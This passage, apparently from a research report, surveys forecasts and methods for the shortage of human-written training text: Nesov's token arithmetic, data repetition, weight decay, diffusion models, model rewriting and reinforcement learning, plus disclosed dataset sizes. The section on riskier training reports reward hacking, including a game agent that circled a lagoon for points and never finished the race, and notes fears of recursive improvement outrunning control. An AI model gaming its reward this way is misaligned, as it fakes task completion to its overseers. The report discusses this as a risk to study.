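Later writers also paid more attention to data centres than to data. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that forecasters who study AI progress closely expect scaling to continue at its current rate for another few years. When nobody understands a trend at all, he suggests assuming that it will continue for about as long as it already has.

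### Nesov's arithmetic for sparse models

In May 2025, Vladimir Nesov, a regular writer on LessWrong, reached a gloomier conclusion about text. He argued in *Slowdown After 2028* that forecasters were using the wrong number of tokens per parameter.

The Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter came from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These give better results for the same compute, but a January 2025 paper found that they also need more text. The best ratio of tokens to active parameters is about three times that of a dense model when one parameter in eight is in use, and about six times when one in 32 is.

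The figure for dense models had risen too. Meta found that about 40 tokens per parameter was best for its largest Llama 3 model. Nesov multiplied this by six and got 240.

With 240 in place of 20, the square-root rule becomes D ≈ √(240/6 × C), or √(40 × C). Nesov applied it to two training runs. He expected the first in 2026, at the data centre that OpenAI's partners were building in Abilene, Texas. Its 400,000 to 500,000 chips, running for three and a half months at 40% of their top speed, would provide about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP:

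√(40 × 4 × 10²⁷) = 4 × 10¹⁴, or 400 trillion tokens

The second would follow in 2028 or 2029, on a system costing $140 billion, and would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP:

√(40 × 5 × 10²⁸) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁵, or 1,400 trillion tokens

The table shows how much depends on the type of model.

| Type of model | Tokens per active parameter | Text for 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Text for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Chinchilla rule | 20 | 115 trillion | 410 trillion |
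| Dense, Llama 3 ratio | 40 | 160 trillion | 580 trillion |
| One parameter in 8 active | 120 | 280 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| One parameter in 32 active | 240 | 400 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

Nesov compared these amounts with the largest datasets developers had disclosed, 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Experiments suggested that five passes over a dataset are nearly as good as five times as much fresh text. Five passes would therefore make 40 trillion tokens almost as useful as 200 trillion, half of what the sparsest model of 2026 would need. A less sparse model could be trained with 46 trillion tokens and six passes. By 2028 the sparsest model would need about 100 trillion tokens and 14 passes, which Nesov doubted would work well.

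The shortage looks even closer by Epoch AI's measure. Its effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes the benefit of repetition, so Nesov's model of 2026 would need more than the whole stock two years before Epoch AI's median date for exhausting it.

The ratio of 240 combines results from two experiments, both far smaller than 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But the amount of text needed grows with the square root of the ratio, so even if the true ratio is half that, the larger run still needs 1,000 trillion tokens. It is less certain that developers would insist on the ideal ratio. A company short of text can choose a less sparse model or add parameters, and accept some wasted compute.

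### Why progress might slow after 2028

Nesov's argument also depended on the cost of compute. Compute in the largest training systems had been growing about 3.55-fold a year. Better value for money accounted for a factor of only 1.4, and higher spending for the rest. A leading system had cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and the Abilene site would cost $22 billion to $28 billion. On that trend a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he considered plausible only if AI had become vastly more profitable by then.

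The compute of a leading system would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Once spending stopped rising, it would grow only 1.4-fold a year, so another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until around 2050. That increase would also improve models less than the first, because developers would have no new human text to train them on.

Reinforcement learning could break this pattern, since it doesn't need more human text. But in May 2025 Nesov saw no public evidence that it kept working beyond a modest amount of training, or that it helped much outside mathematics and programming contests. He cited an experiment that compared models before and after such training on many attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. Training seemed to have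 made the models more reliable at what they could already sometimes do, without adding new abilities.

If that is generally true, pretraining limits what any later training can achieve, and a shortage of text lowers that limit. But reinforcement learning had clearly produced new abilities in AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, so Nesov left the question open and expected an answer by 2028.

He therefore forecast that powerful AI might take decades longer if reinforcement learning didn't produce broad new abilities and the models of about 2030 still fell short of the crucial thresholds. In the comments he wrote that he didn't particularly expect this but couldn't confidently rule it out.

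### What Nesov's readers disputed

Some readers thought he was too optimistic about repetition. The experiments behind the five passes had used fewer than a trillion tokens. One reader suspected that a dataset of 40 trillion already repeats many ideas in different words, since twenty explanations of the Schrödinger equation may teach a model little more physics than ten. Another answered that the world contains a huge number of rare things, some of which may appear only once in a hundred billion tokens, so even unoriginal text helps by adding examples of what the model hasn't yet learned well.

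Another comment pointed to evidence that repetition could go further than Nesov had assumed. In the same set of experiments, two passes over the better half of a dataset had worked better than one pass over all of it. With a compute-optimal amount of training, loss had kept falling for up to about 60 passes. Developers could therefore repeat their best text many times without repeating their worst.

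Nesov had suggested that spare compute might go into training on video. A reader objected that current methods suit text much better. The reader cited Yann LeCun's explanation that a language model chooses the next token from a list of perhaps 65,000, whereas nobody can list all the frames that might come next in a video. Epoch AI's figure of 22 tokens per second measures how far software can compress a video, not how much a language model would learn from it. Epoch AI also found too little research to conclude that training on data other than text improves a model's language ability.

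One reader described a way past the ceiling on reinforcement learning. If training teaches a model to solve on the first attempt problems it used to solve once in a hundred attempts, the developer can have it write training text for a new model. The new model should then start at that level and solve still harder problems once in a hundred attempts. More reinforcement learning would make it solve those reliably, and the cycle could repeat. The reader thought this was plausible in mathematics and programming, but in most sciences the AI would also have to run experiments. Nobody knew whether the cycle would level off.

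One commenter expected the slowdown to become obvious only in 2031 or 2032, because researchers need time to learn how to use larger computers well. After another exchange, Nesov accepted that spending might keep growing slowly, which would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. But a further comment pointed out that chip research depends on chip sales, so computer prices might also fall more slowly.

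### The official version

Governments heard about the data limit mainly through a series of international reports on AI safety. The first, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (May 2024), listed data alongside chips, money and local energy supply as possible bottlenecks. It projected that some models at the end of 2026 would use 40 to 100 times as much training compute as the largest model of 2023.

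The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, discussed the data limit more fully. Its experts thought developers probably had enough pretraining data until 2030 but were highly uncertain about later years. They also found that demand was growing fast enough to exhaust human-written internet text by 2030. Both can be true only if images, video or synthetic data make up the difference. The experts noted that copyright law might put some text off limits, and that checking a single piece of synthetic data in medicine might take an experiment lasting months or years.

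The report also understates how much data larger training runs would need. It cites estimates that images, video and text together could support runs a thousand to ten million times larger than GPT-4's, but gives the data requirement as roughly ten times as much. Under the Chinchilla rule, a thousandfold increase in compute needs about 32 times as much data, and a ten-millionfold increase needs over 3,000 times as much.

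The experts and Nesov largely agreed on timing. They thought today's pace of scaling was feasible until 2030 but would probably become impossible afterwards, because of limits on data, chips, capital and energy.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates the finite supply of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than that two years earlier. The figure is close to Epoch AI's 2022 estimate of good text, which Epoch AI had since raised thirtyfold. The report also considers a 125-fold increase in compute by 2030 if developers meet no hard limit on data. Under the square-root rule, that would require about 11 times as much text.

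### More time, or a riskier kind of training

People worried about AI could draw opposite conclusions from the prospect of a data shortage. The hopeful one is that it would give researchers more time to learn to control advanced AI before it arrives. Amodei came close to this view when he remarked that a blocker might be better. Nesov calculated how long a delay might last but didn't call it good or bad.

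Time gained this way would not be very secure. One of the replies to Nesov noted that people learn from vastly less text than language models do, so better methods must be possible in principle. If a company found such a method after years of slow progress, it could use it at once on all the computers it had built in the meantime.

A shortage could also make AI more dangerous by changing how developers train their models. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text as a person would. Reinforcement learning rewards results, and a model may learn to get the reward in a way its designers never intended. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for scoring points. The program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. A company that can't get more human text might rely more on rewards and so run into this problem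 more often.

Safety researchers have long discussed faulty rewards, but usually as a problem with reinforcement learning itself. Aschenbrenner, Epoch AI, Nesov and the 2025 safety report all discussed learning from rewards or from a model's own attempts as possible ways past a data limit. None of them, when discussing data, warned that scarcity would make AI more dangerous by pushing developers towards these methods. Sutskever came closest. In one talk he predicted both the end of pretraining and less predictable systems, but he didn't blame the shortage for the danger.

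Scarcity probably wasn't the main cause of the change, either. Amodei told Patel that he had wondered as early as 2020, when text still seemed plentiful, whether a company should do as much reinforcement learning as pretraining. He was looking for the most efficient route. He also described several kinds of reinforcement learning, including training from human feedback, as ways to make models behave well. In his view, predicting text teaches a model facts but not what to value. If he is right, a model that only imitates people isn't safe by default, and some training with rewards may make it safer.

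Both conclusions depend on how well reinforcement learning replaces missing text. If it works well, a shortage delays advanced AI only a little, and models end up shaped largely by rewards. If it works badly, something like Nesov's slowdown becomes more likely. By June 2026 developers were using reinforcement learning heavily. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might progress from human-level ability to far beyond it, still puts the data wall first among the possible bottlenecks, but notes that reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks already plays a major role in training.

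The paper also discusses the conversations of millions or billions of people with chatbots as a source of training text that could be both private and powerful. When users and models work on hard problems together, they may produce text slightly better than the model could have written alone. Training on that text would give a better model, which would then produce better conversations. The paper calls this a form of recursive improvement, a process that safety writers have long feared could run too fast for people to control. Companies would also have a strong reason to keep and reuse what people tell their chatbots. Villalobos and colleagues had expected privacy and rivalry between companies to keep most private text out of training, but a chatbot's owner already holds these conversations and doesn't need a rival's permission to use them.

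## How developers stretched and replaced human text

Conversations with chatbots would give developers new text, but most researchers who worked on the shortage tried to get more out of existing text. Some trained models on the same pages many times and looked for ways to limit the harm from repetition. Others had a model rewrite the pages. The big laboratories also turned to training that needs relatively little text and began paying people to create the tasks for it.

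### Repeating the same text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much models gain from extra passes through the same text, when most developers made about one pass. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made a single pass through 178 billion tokens, while another of the same size made four passes through a quarter as much text, 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

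They summed up the results in a formula for the amount of new text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

D′ = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. The table applies the formula to a dataset of any size.

| Passes | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 times the dataset |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
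| 40 | 14.9 times |
| Unlimited | 16 times |

By this formula, extra passes eventually stop helping but never do harm. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen some models get worse, such as those trained for 44 passes, but they left this effect out of the formula because they expected better training settings to prevent it.

The models got worse because they overfitted, memorising particular pages and becoming worse at predicting new ones. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) extended the Chinchilla formula with a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, so it grows with the number of extra passes (R) and the size of the model (N), and shrinks as the amount of distinct text (U) increases. With 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of compute, they then trained the model that each of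 three formulas recommended.

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeated text as new | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| The 2023 formula | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| The 2026 formula with a penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

When text was scarce and compute was plentiful, a larger model trained with fewer passes over the data did best. Muennighoff and colleagues had instead recommended increasing the number of passes slightly faster than model size.

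The newest measurements come from Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*. A token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 new tokens on the second pass. After that the value depended on how much training each parameter got. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, after about this many passes:

2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

That gives 5.5 passes at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at a ratio of 300, so a company that overtrains a small model can repeat its text more. At the Chinchilla ratio, the first pass counts in full and the other 4.5 count for half as much each, so the text is worth 3.25 times its size. Epoch AI's 2024 assumption of a gain of about three therefore holds up well.

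Larger models can usefully repeat a dataset fewer times if it doesn't grow with them. In one of Chai and Xiong's experiments, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. They also calculated that 500 million distinct tokens can usefully train a model of only 164 million parameters, for 5.3 passes, after which more compute makes it worse. A very large model trained briefly may get past this limit, because Chai and Xiong considered only models with at least five training tokens per parameter. The 2.2-billion-parameter model in the table succeeded with fewer than one.

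The order of the text matters too. When Chai and Xiong repeated one part of the dataset several times before moving to the next, the models did much worse than when the same repeats were spread over the whole training run.

### Making it harder to memorise

Developers can also reduce overfitting directly, usually with weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if it is useful again and again, and one that just helps the model remember a single page rarely is. Most developers set weight decay at 0.1, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. When Lovelace and colleagues raised it to 1.0, the penalty for repetition fell by about 70%.

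*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied the extreme case of a developer with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for its best number of passes over the text. The larger models needed a weight decay of about 3.2, over 30 times the usual value. With that setting, each increase in size lowered the loss, though by less each time, and the fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43.

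They got below that limit by training several models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each did better than the curve predicted for a single model of infinite size. Kim and colleagues suggest that each model learns different patterns in the text, which averaging combines. They estimated that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match a larger set of bigger models.

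That figure compares the limits of fitted curves, so no actual model achieved it. More practically, they trained a single model of 300 million parameters to imitate eight such models, and it kept 83% of the benefit. When they trained existing models further on mathematics, using several passes and averaging with 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on the full 73 billion.

Other researchers altered the text so that it differed on each training pass. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the original text and on copies with random tokens hidden. When combined with strong weight decay, this had about the same effect as having 1.3 times as much distinct text, for datasets of 200 to 400 million tokens. The largest model improved most, but its loss fell only from 3.347 to 3.317.

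*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to vary repeated text, using a model with 150 million parameters trained on just 75 million tokens. With ordinary training, loss reached its minimum of 4.015 on the 16th pass through the data, then rose steadily. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.841. Hiding the same share was less effective, perhaps because a wrong word is harder to spot than a gap. The best combination reached 3.805 by replacing a few tokens at random, training the model to predict some passages backwards, and sometimes having it predict a token further ahead instead of the next one.

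They trained their ordinary model with a weight decay of 0.033, whereas Kim and colleagues found that 0.8 worked best for a model of the same size. Stronger weight decay might have produced some of the same improvement, so the gains from the two methods probably overlap.

### Models that fill in blanks

Training a diffusion language model automatically varies the text it repeats. The model receives a page with a random share of the tokens hidden and learns to fill them in from the text on both sides, rather than predicting the next token. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model seldom gets the same exercise twice. To write, it starts with a page of blanks and fills them in over several steps.

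Diffusion models benefit from far more repetition of their training text than ordinary (autoregressive) models trained with the usual settings. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues trained a hundred models of each kind on 25 to 100 million tokens. For the diffusion models, repeated text remained almost as useful as new text for up to 100 passes. On 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model took 50 passes through the text and the best diffusion model took 500, the most the researchers tried in that comparison.

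In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same advantage with more text. A diffusion model with a billion parameters learned about as much from 500 million distinct tokens as an ordinary model did from 1.5 billion. They also trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 150 passes through 10 billion tokens of Python code, and the diffusion model performed better.

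The price is compute. Studies that Prabhudesai and colleagues cite found that diffusion models can need up to 16 times as much compute as ordinary ones to reach the same loss in a single pass. A second paper by Ni's group, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), predicts that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before getting worse. If one pass costs as much as it does for an ordinary model, that would take

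6 × 10 billion × 1,100 trillion ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is roughly three times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, for a model small enough to run on a single good graphics card. The prediction extends curves fitted to much smaller datasets, and nobody has tested it with a run of that size.

Later comparisons suggest that much of diffusion's advantage came from comparing it with weak baselines. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the gain mainly to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that ordinary models do as well or better with similar random noise and weight decay. Xu and colleagues tested this directly on models with 257 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens.

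| Weight decay | Loss of ordinary model | Loss of diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

They reproduced diffusion's clear lead with the usual weight decay, but strong weight decay removed it. The loss reported for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss, so the last row doesn't show that ordinary models are better. Ni and colleagues had found that adding noise to ordinary models only narrowed the gap, so strong weight decay seems to have closed it. Xu and colleagues got similar results with models of up to 664 million parameters, but their experiments used far less text than the 10 billion tokens of Python. A developer short of text can probably get most of diffusion's benefit with the ordinary design, which takes less compute to train.

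### Having a model rewrite the web

Developers can have a model rewrite a web page in clearer prose, or turn it into a tutorial, a table or a list of questions and answers. For example, the model might turn a sentence about the military origins of the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, into a question about where the method came from and a short answer. The new text contains the same facts, but a model trained on it has to predict them in a different context.

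In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) used this to recover pages that developers normally throw away. They trained a model with only a billion parameters to rewrite pages, rewarding it for text that a second model judged to be of higher quality. To stop it from inventing things, they also rewarded it for keeping the page's meaning and layout and for adding no more than a quarter to its length. A filter selected the best 7.2 billion tokens from their 72 billion tokens of web text. They then rewrote the whole collection and added the best 7.2 billion tokens of rewritten text.

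A model with 1.4 billion parameters trained only on the best human pages scored 28.6 on 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Adding the rewritten text raised the score to 29.7, while adding the same amount of human text from lower in the ranking reduced it to 27.1. Rewriting had therefore made unhelpful pages worth training on. Yu and Xiong estimate that their method makes good human text go two to three times as far.

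Their next system, SynPro, also adapts to the model being trained. When that model stops improving, SynPro retrains the rewriting model to focus on material that the model being trained hasn't yet learned. Yu and Xiong gave each model a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends and trained it until it stopped improving.

| Parameters | Human tokens available | Repetition was worth | SynPro was worth | Ratio |
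|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion new tokens | 34.1 billion | 5.2 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7 |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4 |

With 1.2 billion human tokens, the smallest model's gain was even larger, at 8.6 times. The two larger models did slightly better than models trained on the same number of tokens of new human text, which would mean that training on good rewrites works better than training on more human text.

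Part of the gain may reflect practice at answering questions, since all these figures come from multiple-choice tests and much of the rewritten text consists of questions and answers. The 1.1-billion-parameter model beat its rival by 45.9% to 40.6% on a quiz about everyday knowledge, but lost by 49.2% to 52.6% on a test of how a passage continues. The rewriting model had also learned from far more text than the model trained on its rewrites, and the rewrites may contain some of that extra knowledge.

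This second problem is worse when the helper adds its own reasoning. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model explain the difficult parts of each document step by step, then added the explanation to the original. They report that this makes training about three times as efficient. In a test with 10 billion tokens of documents, an 8-billion-parameter model kept improving when trained on the expanded text, while one that made four passes over the originals levelled off. When text was plentiful, the same method raised the score on school mathematics problems from 19.2% to 50.1%. But the model that wrote the explanations was already good at mathematics, so the new model was learning partly from its explanations and not only from the original documents.

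Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, removed most of the advantage of having a stronger model do the rewriting. They trained a model on a single pass through 5 billion tokens of human text, then taught it to follow instructions using only 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten. They had this model rewrite the original text and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model did better on general text than any model trained on the originals alone.

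Models can learn more from human text when a model rewrites it, even if the rewriting model knows little beyond that text. The best share of rewrites in the training data grew with compute. For the largest model, it was 13% with enough compute for three passes over the originals and 71% with enough for 24. Trained on the originals alone, that model got worse after three passes. For answering questions, training on human text alone was still best until there was enough compute for more than six passes.

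Rewriting takes extra computation, and its benefits have limits. Reading and rewriting a token takes about four operations per parameter of the rewriting model, compared with six per parameter to train on it. If both models are the same size, rewriting adds two thirds to the computation needed to train on that token. The gains were smaller when Roberts and colleagues started from a better web dataset. In another experiment, with plentiful human text and an outside rewriting model, the best share of rewrites for predicting general text was only 32% even for their largest model, which had 22 billion parameters, though for code and mathematics rewrites alone were best.

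These corpora are all tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used to train a leading model. The 22-billion-parameter model is the best evidence that rewriting still helps larger models, but it wasn't short of human text.

### Training on tasks instead of text

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, people supply the problems and a way to check the answers, and the model generates nearly all of its own training text by attempting each problem several times.

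If a problem takes 200 tokens to state and the model makes 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, the attempts total 160,000 tokens, 800 times the length of the problem. A hundred thousand such problems would give 16 billion tokens of attempts from 20 million tokens of human writing. The developer can repeat this with a better model and get different attempts.

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported the results of training a base model with rewards instead of worked solutions. It had pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and at this stage rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. The share of problems the model solved on the first attempt in AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

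This training gets little information from each attempt. A result of right or wrong carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was, while pretraining corrects the model at every token. Many common methods also score each attempt against the average for the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all the attempts succeed or all fail. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the current model solves some of the time, because old ones stop being useful as the model improves. They also need checkers that the model can't fool.

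### New abilities or old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether such training teaches models anything new. The main evidence that it mostly brings out abilities the models had already learned in pretraining is the Tsinghua University experiment that Nesov cited. Given enough attempts, the original models solved more problems than the trained ones.

In 2025, researchers led by a group at the University of Washington trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family with random rewards. Its score on a mathematics test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have brought out a method the model already had. Models from other families gained little or nothing, which suggests that the gains depend heavily on what a model learned in pretraining.

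On the other side, researchers at Nvidia argued in May 2025 that most experiments had stopped training too early. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic. It then solved some kinds of puzzle that the original model had failed at every attempt. It improved most in the areas where it had started weakest, and least in those it already handled well.

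Counting many attempts can also overstate the original model's ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guesses at random a thousand times has a 63% chance of hitting the right one. A model that eventually gets the answer may therefore not have found a valid solution. This is less of a problem in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes all the tests.

Results from 2026 haven't settled the dispute. The rewriting model in SynPro fits the sceptical view, because reinforcement learning made it reliable at something it could already do some of the time. The share of its question-and-answer texts that were faithful to the source rose from 34.8% to 96.1%. However, its rewards came from other models, not from a strict checker.

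Work on open problems suggests the opposite. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system that writes computer-checked proofs, solved a problem about factorials from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list, and AI systems have since solved much harder ones. No model could have copied those proofs from its training text. But such systems search for a long time and build on techniques that people wrote down, so a new proof doesn't show how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning.

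The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because making each step more reliable can let a model complete longer tasks. If a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the proof about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. A few hundred attempts by the original model would almost certainly not produce the proof, so the improved model would appear to have a new ability, even though the original could already do each step some of the time.

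### Paying people to write tasks

Good tasks run out too, so AI companies pay people to make more. Experts write problems with answers or marking schemes. Software firms build training environments, such as a copy of an online shop or an accounting program, where a model does a job and a program checks the result.

Reliable figures for this spending are scarce because most contracts are private, and the available ones measure different things.

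| Date | What was measured | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Surge AI's revenue, according to Reuters | over $1 billion |
| 2024 | Scale AI's revenue, according to Reuters | $870 million |
| September 2025 | Spending on environments that Anthropic discussed for the next year, according to The Information | over $1 billion |
| October 2025 | Mercor's payments to its contractors, according to the company | over $1.5 million a day |
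| July 2026 | The whole industry's spending with data vendors, according to DePue | about $7 billion a year |

Surge AI, Scale AI and Mercor hire people to produce training data. Their sales also include older kinds of work, such as rating a chatbot's answers, so only part of the money pays for new tasks. Mercor said its contractors earned about $85 an hour on average. At that rate, $1.5 million a day pays for more than 6 million hours of work a year.

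Existing private text is far cheaper than new text written by experts. Before Reddit went public in 2024, it disclosed licensing contracts worth a total of $203 million, some of them with AI companies. Villalobos and colleagues had estimated that Reddit contains 0.6 trillion tokens, which makes the price about $340 per million tokens. An expert who earns $85 an hour and types 40 words a minute produces about 3,000 tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about $28,000. A good task can be worth the higher price because a model can attempt it thousands of times.

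### What still depends on human text

Repetition, weight decay and diffusion only increase what a model learns from human text the developer already has. They can't add facts missing from that text, and for ordinary models the gains so far have been equivalent to a small multiple of the original dataset. Rewriting depends on human text both for the source pages and for training the model that rewrites them. Roberts and colleagues showed that the same text can serve both purposes, but a rewriting model that adds facts missing from the source pages must have learned them elsewhere.

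Reinforcement learning can work without human solutions, and sometimes without human tasks. In 2025 researchers had a model invent its own programming exercises and check the answers by running the code, but the model had already been pretrained. AlphaZero could learn Go starting from random play because even random moves finish a game, and one side wins. A language model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a correct two-token answer about once in 10 billion attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward.

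Pretraining on human text makes a model good enough that some of its attempts succeed, and the content of the pretraining data affects how much the model can learn later. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same worked solutions. Both had been pretrained on 100 billion tokens, one on ordinary documents and the other on documents with added explanations. The first solved 1.0% of AIME problems and the second solved 35.2%. The difference came from reasoning that human authors had left out and another model had filled in, but that model had itself first been trained on human text.

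## The forecasts compared with training runs up to late 2026

Every leading model is still trained first on human text, so the most direct test of the forecasts is how much of it each developer used. Developers who publish a figure give the number of tokens processed in training, which counts a page twice if the model was trained on it twice.

### Disclosed dataset sizes

These figures come from the developers' own reports.

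| Date | Model | Tokens | What they consisted of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 0.3 trillion | Text, about half a pass over the dataset |
| 2022 | Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 1.4 trillion | Text and code, with 3.4 passes over Wikipedia |
| 2023 | Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | 3.5 trillion | Mostly web pages |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 (Meta) | 15 trillion | Text and code |
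| April 2025 | Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 36 trillion | Text in 119 languages, some of it synthetic or extracted from PDFs |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 40 trillion | Text, images and video |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 15.5 trillion | Text and code, some of it rewritten by a model |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | over 32 trillion | Text and code |

The largest disclosed training dataset grew about 130-fold in just under five years, from GPT-3 to Llama 4 Scout. That is 2.7-fold a year, slightly faster than the 2.4-fold a year in Epoch AI's 2024 forecast.

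The last part of that growth wasn't all new human text. Meta described Llama 4's whole data mixture as more than 30 trillion tokens, so Scout may have been trained on part of it twice. Some of the tokens were images and video. Alibaba used its own models to extract text from PDFs and to write textbooks, exercises and code.

At 2.4-fold growth a year, datasets would have gone from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to 36 trillion in April 2025. Qwen3, released that month, was trained on exactly that many, and Scout on slightly more. The same trend gives 86 trillion in April 2026 and about 155 trillion in December. DeepSeek-V4 is far below both figures, and no other model in the table comes close to them. Newer models, such as Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI described in July 2026, could still change this, because one very large run by any developer would put the maximum back on the trend.

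A shortage of text is one possible reason for the gap, since these datasets are already larger than the roughly 26 trillion usable tokens in Common Crawl.

Another is the cost of training on more text. The coding start-up Magic says in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, or roughly half of what GPT-3 took. That implies DeepSeek used around 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its model. The Chinchilla rule recommends only 5 trillion tokens for that much compute, and DeepSeek had already used more than six times as many. Training the same model on 86 trillion tokens would have taken 2.7 times as much compute, for a modest improvement.

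Choosing better text may also help developers more than adding text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. The newer datasets cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and the newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which calls for about 6 billion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio. The 2019 dataset already had 9 billion, so the gain from newer datasets probably came from better text rather than more of it.

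Patel and Han expect strict filtering to help large models less, because it leaves so little text that a developer has to repeat it dozens of times. If large models learn well from lower-quality pages, more of the web is usable than Epoch AI assumed. Counting half of the indexed web instead of a fifth would raise the estimate of distinct usable text from about 100 trillion tokens to 255 trillion.

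### What the closed laboratories may have used

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish token counts for their leading models, which may well have the largest datasets of all. Their training compute gives a rough idea of what is possible. If r is the number of training tokens per active parameter, the square-root rule becomes

D ≈ √(r/6 × C)

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate this compute. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve, revealing three powerful internal models") that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took far less. On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

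Nesov replied there that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, given the word "most", and he used 3 × 10²⁶ as a working figure for Fable 5. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, with some of that used for reinforcement learning. The table shows how much text each amount of compute implies if all of it was used for pretraining.

| Tokens per active parameter | 10²⁶ FLOP (ceiling for most 2026 Claude models) | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Nesov's figure for Fable 5) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4) |
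|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla rule) | 18 trillion | 32 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 60 | 32 trillion | 55 trillion | 71 trillion |
| 240 (Nesov's 2025 ratio for very sparse models) | 63 trillion | 110 trillion | 141 trillion |
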